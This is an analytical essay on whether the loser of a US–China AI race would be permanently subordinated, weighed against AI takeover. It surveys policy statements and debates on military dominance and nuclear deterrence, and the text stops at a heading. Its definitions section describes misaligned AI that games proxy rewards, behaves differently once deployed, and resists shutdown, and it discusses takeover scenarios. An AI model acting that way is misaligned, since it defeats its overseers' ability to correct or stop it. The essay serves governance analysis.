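# Would the Loser of the US–China AI Race Be Permanently Subordinated? Defeat by a Rival Compared with AI Takeover

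## What would it mean to lose the AI race for good?

The AI race is the competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and turn it into economic and military power. Many American officials, executives and analysts believe that the first country to build a sufficiently advanced system will dominate the other from then on. Critics answer that an AI outside anyone's control would be worse than a victorious rival, and that racing makes losing control more likely. Some also question whether both countries are in the same race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all. Much of the argument depends on what people mean by "lose" and "permanent", which varies widely.

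### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a stricter definition, which requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and to act on its own over long periods. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in virtually every field. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. ASI might follow AGI quickly, because an AI that can do AI research can help build a better AI researcher, which can then help build an even better one. This feedback loop is usually called an "intelligence explosion".

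An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without malice. Developers train systems with rewards that stand in for what they want, and a capable system may find unforeseen ways to earn those rewards. Developers also see what a system does in training but learn much less about why, so a system that behaved well in training can behave differently in use. Rendall and colleagues think the main danger from a misaligned superintelligence is that it would harm people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by using up resources they need. Such a system would also have reason to resist being shut down, since that would keep it from achieving almost any goal it had.

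An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain control of the future against the will of humans, including the state that built them. Policy documents more often use the broader term "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to advanced AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people hand over control passively. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Humans could still regain control in the first case but not in the second, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the definition, bases its taxonomy on that difference.

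Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade loss of control by how many people it harms, how badly, and how hard it is to stop. The lowest grade is "deviations", which people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, though this may take enormous resources. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. They also note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat loss of control as permanent. A full takeover belongs near the top of the scale, but whether people could ever undo one is open to argument and can't be settled by definition.

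The last term, "decisive strategic advantage", concerns states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to permit "complete world domination". This standard is very demanding. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that it depends on the era, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant power may need to be safe from future attacks as well. For example, the United States and Russia can destroy each other with nuclear weapons, but neither can rule the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses a narrower idea, a "decisive military advantage" over states that lack superintelligence.

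### Four grades of defeat

The mildest way to lose is to lag behind. Scott Alexander's essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* discusses who won the races for electricity, cars and computers. A few inventors and founders got rich, some cities became industrial centres, and every developed country now has all three. If AI is similar, a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI, much as a country behind in stealth technology has somewhat worse planes. This could matter a good deal if a war broke out while the country was behind. Otherwise it would catch up by copying or stealing what it needed.

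Dependence is worse. A country whose hospitals, banks and arms factories all ran on models housed in its rival's data centres would still govern itself and might even be richer than before, but the supplier could raise the price or cut off the service. A mild version already exists in the chip trade, where Washington decides which advanced chips Nvidia may ship to China and has repeatedly loosened those rules. The supplier can also attach political terms. Mateusz, in work done at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, cites a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coalition of democracies to share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that support its strategy. Dependence could also deepen on its own if an economic lead compounds until no policy feasible for the follower can restore the balance, which RAND calls a "decisive economic advantage".

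Political subordination begins when the loser has to accept the winner's terms on matters of state. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes an American proposal for one version of this. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference in its internal affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept a regime of non-proliferation and safety rules, but only because refusing looked worse. The Chinese government would keep its borders and institutions, but it would presumably lose the freedom to build a rival superintelligence, and with it the most obvious route back to parity.

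In conquest or regime change, the winner disarms the loser and replaces its government or takes its territory. Amadori and colleagues cite other strategists who liken a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors, and its rivals to the Aztecs. Superiority alone would not be enough for this. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to install or keep the government it wanted. He also describes advantages well short of domination, such as a better bargaining position or the ability to win a war while taking heavy losses.

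The four grades therefore require very different amounts of power. A country can fall behind or become dependent without its rival holding anything like a decisive strategic advantage. Forcing terms on a nuclear-armed great power, or overthrowing its government, probably requires something close to one. A state that had the advantage might also choose not to use all of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that a victorious democracy might not interfere much with other countries, or might use its position to spread and entrench liberal democracy.

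### Three senses of "permanent"

In everyday political talk, a "permanent" defeat is often one that lasts for decades. Soviet control of Hungary began in the late 1940s and lasted most of a lifetime for someone who was thirty at the time, but it ended in 1989.

The same case illustrates a defeat that the loser cannot reverse by its own efforts. Hungarians revolted in 1956, and Soviet troops crushed the revolt. Hungary could not have removed a determined Soviet Union alone. Soviet control ended because Moscow was no longer willing to enforce it. A state in this position cannot determine whether it recovers, but it may still recover if the victor weakens, splits, changes its mind or meets a stronger rival.

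A defeat that no one can reverse closes off all of those routes too. The clearest model is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external. Bostrom notes that when one state goes bad, outside forces normally limit the damage: competitors overtake it, other states invade or intervene, some of its people emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and more successful societies give reformers a model. A bad singleton would face none of these, because no other society would exist outside it. He thinks a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies also let it suppress every internal challenge. Lock-in is the general term for a political order or set of values becoming stable enough to last indefinitely.

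Strictly speaking, permanent subordination belongs to this last sense, in which the defeated state survives but can never again contest the victor's position. A defeat is recoverable if the loser or its successors could later reverse it, even after a long wait and with outside help. Subordination is therefore permanent only if the winning state holds together and keeps both its lead and its will to dominate. Amadori and colleagues observe that it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race could maintain even its own internal stability.

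The harshness of a defeat is a poor guide to how long it will last. Poland lost all its territory to its neighbours by 1795, but it became a state again in 1918 after the empires that had divided it collapsed. A country that relied comfortably on another's AI might stay dependent forever if the supplier's lead kept growing and nobody had much reason to resist.

### Four positions on defeat and takeover

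There are four views one might take of how defeat by a rival compares with takeover by an AI.

**Defeat and takeover are both irreversible.** This view usually starts from the premise that superintelligence could overwhelm any state that lacks it. Whoever directs it could then rule everyone else, and if nobody directs it, the system itself could rule. Rendall and colleagues describe this in terms of international relations: a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy among states with a hierarchy, and an AI that escaped control could end up at the top instead. Someone who holds this view must weigh two catastrophes against each other and can't dismiss either as temporary.

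**Only takeover is irreversible.** On this view, states and superintelligent machines differ in kind. A victorious government still has to deal with foreigners who copy its technology, populations that resist occupation, and its own changes of leadership, whereas a superintelligence might have no such weaknesses. Mateusz thinks an AI system might be able to seize or badly destabilise civilisation even if it couldn't reliably tilt the geopolitical order towards one country without morally unacceptable harm. Alexander thinks the race has a finishing line only if AI improves itself extremely fast, and he expects even the winner would then lose control. In slower scenarios, the loser would lag behind.

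**Only defeat is a serious prospect.** This position is mainly about likelihood. Its holders can agree that an AI takeover would last forever and still think it too improbable to drive policy. Their view rests on what Amadori and colleagues identify as the central belief of a "dominance doctrine", that the operators of a superintelligence will have the technical means to keep it under their control. The remaining question is who those operators will be. Adherents of the contrasting "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance but predict that humans will lose control.

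**Neither is irreversible.** The most common argument for this position is that AI will be powerful but will spread through the world as earlier technologies did. Katzke and Futerman grant that if AI diffused gradually, like the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" go further. They do not expect AI to produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others, or to cause human extinction, though they may still expect mass unemployment or extreme concentrations of wealth. Someone could also hold this position while expecting very serious accidents, if they thought the accidents would resemble the bounded losses of control that Stix and colleagues describe, which people can contain, though only with some sacrifice.

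Few people need to commit to just one of these positions. Many of the experts in the survey by Amadori and colleagues hedge across doctrines, and a government could sensibly do the same by giving each some probability.

### Why recovery changes how much risk to accept

During the Cold War, some Americans said "Better dead than Red", meaning that defeat was worse than a risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable. Whether that gamble could ever make sense depends heavily on whether the defeat would last.

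An example with invented numbers shows how much the case for racing depends on whether defeat is permanent. Suppose a state would lose 100 units of value in an irreversible AI takeover and 50 in permanent subordination, and that racing lowers its chance of defeat by 40 percentage points. That reduction is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20 units, so racing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of takeover by less than 20 percentage points. If the state would instead recover from defeat within a few decades and lose only 10 units, the same reduction is worth 4 units, and racing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of takeover by less than 4 points.

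The same reasoning applies to takeover. If people could regain control from a misaligned AI, and the total loss were 20 units instead of 100, the acceptable extra risk in the second case would rise back to 20 points. It therefore matters whether each outcome is reversible. An argument that assumes defeat is permanent but takeover is reversible will almost automatically favour racing, and the opposite assumptions will favour caution.

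Whether the loser could recover can also change how a state should respond to a rival that is already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the pro-racing view, which they reject, as a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races, though only the order of these numbers matters. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, but against a racing rival this depends on defeat (0) being worse than a two-sided race (2). Defeat would be less bad if the loser could recover. If that made it better than a two-sided race with all its dangers, holding back would be the better response.

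A conquest that killed tens of millions of people would be a horror even if the country later regained its independence. A state also cannot know in advance that it will recover. If a defeat had a one-in-five chance of being permanent, its expected harm in the example would be 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 units, and the acceptable extra takeover risk would be about 7 points. That is nearly double the figure for a state certain to recover, but well below the 20 points for a state certain that it would not.

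## Who says the loser would be permanently subordinated?

Very few officials or AI executives have said outright that the loser of an AI race could never recover. Most have said the winner will dominate, without saying for how long. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that a lead might last, but he was writing about an American lead. The bluntest claims that defeat would be permanent come from commentators and from critics summarising what they think Washington believes.

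### 2023 to 2025: dominance, usually without a duration

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the claim in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as writing that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China "wins global dominance" and the West does not. He didn't say how long that dominance would last. He took his proposed strategy from Ronald Reagan's line about the Cold War, "We win, they lose". If anything, that comparison suggests the loser's subordination would not be permanent, because the Soviet Union lost and broke up, but Russia kept its nuclear arsenal and was contesting American power again within two decades.

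In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", mainly on military grounds. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, followed that November with *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission expected AGI to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most people call superintelligence. Its stated goal was "U.S. AGI leadership", but it did not claim in the recommendation that this leadership would last or that the runner-up could never regain its position.

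Amodei had gone further on duration in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published a month earlier. The coalition of democracies he proposed would scale up AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips, with a share of the benefits as the carrot and superior military power as the stick. He thought the democracies might be able to turn this superiority into a durable advantage, and he called the optimistic outcome an "eternal 1991". Their worst adversaries would end up "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", a line Paul Triolo attacks in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). The bargain was to give up competing with the democracies. A state that accepted it and could never back out would be permanently subordinated in the strict sense. The loser in this scenario, though, is China or another autocracy, and Amodei offered the plan only as a best guess.

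Amodei compared an American and a Chinese victory in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American performance, in some respects, at lower cost. He argued that DeepSeek's progress made restrictions on chip sales more important. If the restrictions worked, he expected a world that was "at least temporarily" unipolar, with the most powerful models only in the hands of the United States and its allies. He said it was unclear whether this would last. But 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes him as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", since AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

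Amodei thought that even if China only matched the US in AI, it could put more talent and money into military uses. Together with its industrial base, this might bring China a "commanding lead on the global stage, not just for AI but for everything" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, 2025). He therefore feared a very broad defeat for America, but he attached the self-reinforcing loop and the possibility of a lasting lead to an American victory. One could reasonably assume that the same loop would work for China if it got ahead, but he did not make that argument in this passage.

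In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether Americans would find themselves enslaved to Chinese-mediated AI if the US paused and China did not. Slaves can't usually free themselves, so "enslaved" suggests a defeat that the loser can't reverse alone. But Vance was asking a question, and "mediated" sounds more like extreme dependence on a rival's systems than like conquest.

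The White House opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance". It said the winner would set the world's AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This is a claim about market power and influence, since countries can change suppliers, even if doing so is slow and expensive. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven ...". Someone with that view is unlikely to expect an intelligence explosion to make the victory permanent soon.

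Outside government, the wording varied. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, warned that countries that fell behind would be "dependent on foreign technology and vulnerable to coercion", which is serious but reversible in principle. Waller's *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* came much closer to permanent subordination, but still only as a possibility: "Falling behind may mean never catching up."

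### The claims of 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) discussed how AI could strengthen dictatorships. He wrote that China had "hands down the clearest path" to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare", according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*. Surveillance and propaganda could become so complete that citizens could not resist. This is a claim about how long a government could hold down its own people, and a further argument is needed to show that it could hold down a rival state for as long. Amodei also urged democracies to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports, so he evidently thought that outsiders could still weaken such regimes.

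His company, Anthropic, was more explicit about time. *2028*, a policy paper it published in May 2026, warned that the word "race" could falsely suggest "a finish line, after which one side will conclusively secure victory", and predicted an ongoing contest instead. But it also urged the United States to "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and argued that more computing power produces better algorithms and eventually "a durable lead in AI itself". These statements are compatible if "durable" means lasting for years with constant upkeep. Anthropic thought Washington could squander its advantage just by leaving loopholes in export controls, so it can't have regarded the lead as already permanent.

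Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most final-sounding statement from a serving official. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he told an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." If China pulled away, he added, "nothing else would matter", and the huge American defence budget would not protect the country. Taken literally, this rules out recovery. But he may have been speaking for emphasis, since *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, in The Straits Times, suggests he was aiming at Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

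But in Dallas on the same day, according to El Financiero's *EU advierte que 'no habrá pasado mañana' si China toma delantera* (2026), Bessent argued that China could never overtake the United States because its companies merely copy American models, and a pupil who copies someone's homework can't get a higher mark. Both statements could be true, since the first describes what would happen if China won and the second denies that it will. But the second is hard to reconcile with his argument that America can't pause because China won't. If Chinese companies could only copy, they could catch up during an American pause but not pull ahead.

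Amodei cited Bessent with approval a few days later, while proposing that American companies slow down by no more than their lead allowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Projects associated with the Communist Party would risk losing control of their AI. Even if they avoided this, he wrote, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones, but he did not say how long that dominance would last.

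President Trump rejected the slowdown. In a post quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" without specifying what the winner gets or how long it keeps it. He also insisted that the United States was ahead of everyone and would stay there. Leavy (2026) thought Trump's instinct was right in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

People who reject the idea of permanent victory often state it more plainly than its supporters do. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the dominant view in Washington as the belief that the first country to reach AGI gets "a durable, possibly permanent lead". Transformer attributes the Biden administration's chip controls partly to a belief in "irreversible dominance". These critics may well be right about what officials say in private. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation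 they had with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Still, critics have some incentive to attack the strongest version of a thesis, because "permanent" is harder to defend than "large and dangerous". In these public statements, the idea of a lasting American lead has clearer advocates than the idea of a permanent Chinese one.

### The step from a better model to domination

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he thinks Amodei's claim about a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He first objects that "lead" could mean almost anything. One country might have the best model for hard mathematics while the other uses AI in more of its factories, and the best model in September might be second best in October.

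Bauschard argues that governments should worry about a specific difference in what one side can do to the other. He accepts that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it had a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. The advantage would matter much less if the system worked only in tests, if China couldn't deploy it at scale, or if the next American model closed the gap. Similarly, a country whose AI scored higher on benchmarks would still have to find the minerals for drones, make the components, build the factories, train the units and move everything to the front.

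Anthropic had already supplied part of the missing step in May, when it claimed that a government could field a new capability in targeting or swarm coordination "in weeks, not years", and that frontier AI would also speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. Graylin gives evidence that military adoption is slower, at least in the United States. He notes that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national-security use, and he cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. A military that takes a year to adopt a model might gain little from a six-month lead. But Graylin thinks Chinese government agencies face far fewer such delays, so a Chinese lead could be more worrying.

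Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will stay obedient whenever a government wants to use it in war, even though Amodei warns elsewhere in the same essay that it could escape human control. This criticism is less fair, because Amodei warns that the Chinese projects might either lose control of their systems or keep control and dominate other countries.

A harder question for Amodei is how powerful the AI would have to be. If it is only somewhat better than the rival's, factories, alliances, energy and logistics still matter, and domination doesn't follow. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the leading state to stay in control of an AI so powerful that none of these matter. Amodei's view therefore needs a range of capability in which AI can overwhelm a great power but remains under the leading state's control. Such a range may exist, but neither Amodei's short passage nor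 Bauschard settles whether it does.

### What Chinese speakers say

Chinese speakers have mostly denied that any country can monopolise AI. In September 2026 Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* relays his remarks from the *South China Morning Post*. Gao, who is not a government spokesman, accused Washington of militarising AI and said that China's open-source models and control of rare earths would frustrate the attempt. His argument assumes that American dominance is a real enough prospect to need preventing, but also that China can prevent it, partly through resources unrelated to the quality of its models.

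A Chinese AI engineer had answered Amodei's DeepSeek essay in similar terms in 2025. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* summarises the engineer's view that export controls and model races may change the pace of competition, but that the United States won't monopolise AI and China won't be locked out. The *Global Times*, a newspaper the Communist Party controls, responded more angrily to the slowdown Amodei proposed in 2026, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). This complaint resembles the American fear, except that China is the country a rival would shut out.

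Official planning documents use much calmer language. According to Transformer, the Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic problems, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If Chinese leaders really think of AI this way, they should expect a country that falls behind to be poorer and more dependent, but to still have a chance to catch up.

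### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Observers disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI. Transformer argues that it isn't, and cites more than the lack of any mention of AGI in the AI+ Initiative. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, includes only a cautious promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has not moved to concentrate computing power in one place, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI programme of the kind Silicon Valley imagines. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. The AI company Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that making language models ever larger will produce AGI, and think an AI would need a body and experience of the physical world.

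The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all voiced ambitions to reach AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap on which AGI is only the starting point. AI would first learn from humans, then act autonomously to assist them, and finally improve itself and surpass them. This is a plan for superintelligence, but it is a company's plan, announced at its cloud-computing conference, and doesn't tell us much about what the Chinese state intends to do.

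American security organisations see a more deliberate Chinese campaign. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Antonio-Vila, 2025) summarises a report by Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project that describes a state-directed effort to dominate global AI. The think tank FDD (2025) told the US Commerce Department that Beijing was pouring resources into AI "in a bid to displace Washington as the leading global power". Beijing's own goal since 2017 has been to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

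Both sides could be largely right, because they are partly answering different questions. A government can try to lead the world in AI by putting good models into factories, drones and foreign markets without betting on AGI. There is strong evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but only weak evidence that its government is racing to build AGI. This isn't completely reassuring, because a government might hide such a programme, and American behaviour could provoke one. Rendall and colleagues leave room for this, saying only that China does not "yet" appear bent on such a race.

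If Beijing is not racing to AGI, America is less likely to lose such a race than the loudest warnings imply. But that would not change how long a defeat lasted, because a country that reached AGI first without really trying to would have the same advantages as one that had raced.

### Who built the narrative

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that the race to a decisive advantage is largely a story that people and organisations in the United States created. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he calls this story dangerous because it misdescribes China and could come true if enough people act on it. He and three co-authors traced its origins in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), and one of them set out much of the evidence in Transformer.

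These warnings date from 2017, when China's new AI plan alarmed American defence and technology circles. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, while testifying after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large defence contracts. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that reportedly now manages more than $1.5 billion.

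After the release of ChatGPT, many American policymakers came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Triolo points out that Bostrom had discussed decisive strategic advantage in connection with open and closed AI development, but had not applied it to great-power rivalry. Transformer names several think tanks and the foundation Open Philanthropy, which funded two of them, as influences on the Biden administration. It also discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is its own main funder. Tarun Chhabra, one of the people whom *WIRED* linked to the origins of the chip controls, later worked in the White House and then spoke for Anthropic in the Senate. There Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

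The story has also helped companies fight regulation. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, used money from Andreessen's firm to run a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and used it to support every policy it wanted, including weaker copyright restrictions on training data. These campaigns needed the public to fear falling behind, even if no one believed it would be permanent, which may be one reason so few of the statements mention duration.

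All this is good evidence about who promoted the narrative and who gained from it, but it doesn't show that the narrative is false. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* dismisses the China threat as "nothing more than a performative manipulation", but Transformer itself allows that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and Graylin concedes that policymakers may have seen intelligence that the public hasn't. People who profit from a claim may still be right, though their interest in it is a reason to want to see the evidence.

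The interests do not all favour the same view. Anthropic invokes China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sceptics can have interests too. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. Such motives are a reason to discount unsupported claims from either camp, including Andreessen's about global dominance and Bessent's about the day after tomorrow, but they don't affect whether an AI lead would compound faster than a rival could copy it.

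## How could a lead in AI become lasting military dominance?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) contains one of the few public arguments that go step by step from a lead in AI research to military domination. He wants the United States to win, but the same steps would apply to a Chinese lead.

### From automated research to a disarmed rival

The argument starts with an intelligence explosion. The leading country would run many copies of an automated AI researcher, and within months it might go from roughly human-level systems to far more capable ones. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best humans, working day and night.

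Some of them would work on weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks they could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, the armies of 1900 would have gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Robot factories would mass-produce the new weapons, including millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

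Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of 20 to 30 years can be this decisive. If AI made military technology advance ten times as fast as usual, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent. He thinks even a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the first superintelligences might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking alone.

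The Gulf War is a better example of winning a campaign than of subordinating a country. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. Unlike China and the United States, Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrents too. Better sensors could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border undetected and sabotage the rival's arsenal, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The leader might even find a way to switch off the rival's weapons remotely.

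None of this makes the advantage permanent, since a rival two years behind might have the same weapons two years later. Aschenbrenner writes that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind", but he explains how only in the chapter's last footnote. There he predicts a limited window before the leader has "irreversibly pulled away". The window closes when the leader turns its superintelligence into a sufficient physical advantage, such as an impenetrable missile defence or swarms of drones. Until then, the rival can still catch up or try to disable the leader's data centres. A temporary lead therefore becomes permanent when the leader has used its AI to field something that the rival can neither match in time nor destroy.

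### Could a superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligent AI could enable a country to overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent. His argument appears in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its own survival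 would presumably accept a very high risk.

To escape the auction, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed the rival's whole arsenal or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time, without a realistic rehearsal. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would then have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there would be almost a one-in-ten chance that at least one survived. A real attacker would be worse off because it wouldn't know these percentages. Fearon can't see how an AI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody has ever tried.

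The defender can also make the problem harder. It can build decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and choose its moves at random. If new sensors could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from enough sensors to find every weapon may be beyond any computer. Missile defence also can't stop bombs that arrive by other means. A worried state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's country in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of concern about American missile defences.

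Aschenbrenner's best answer is that these measures take time, which his scenario may not allow. Fearon accepts that time lags could matter in conventional war, and that a country able to disable its rival's command systems while protecting its own could gain a great deal in the short run. He expects a cyberattack on nuclear forces to work only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the government. But an attacker that had already prepared those strikes might need the cyberattack to work for only a few hours. Much therefore depends on whether the rival prepares before the breakthrough. Decoys and isolated command systems don't require superintelligence, so a government aware of Aschenbrenner's argument has good reason to start on them now.

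Another possible answer is that a superintelligence would find methods no human has thought of. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players invent the rules as they go. He admits that he has no defence against an AI that can brainwash a country's leaders. But he argues that if AI could do that, no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust their own government with it, so racing to build it would make little sense. This argument doesn't show that such powers are impossible.

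Fearon's argument is strongest against the idea that a country could confidently conquer a nuclear power soon after a breakthrough. It is weaker if the leader has many years to improve its defences and the loser can't keep up. Even an imperfect defence would give the leader an advantage in a crisis, because a government that expected to lose two cities could take much bigger risks than one that expected to lose fifty. Nuclear weapons are also less useful for protecting lesser interests. Fearon grants that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A loser could suffer defeats like these and still keep its independence, its arsenal and its chance to recover.

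### Stealing and copying the leader's AI

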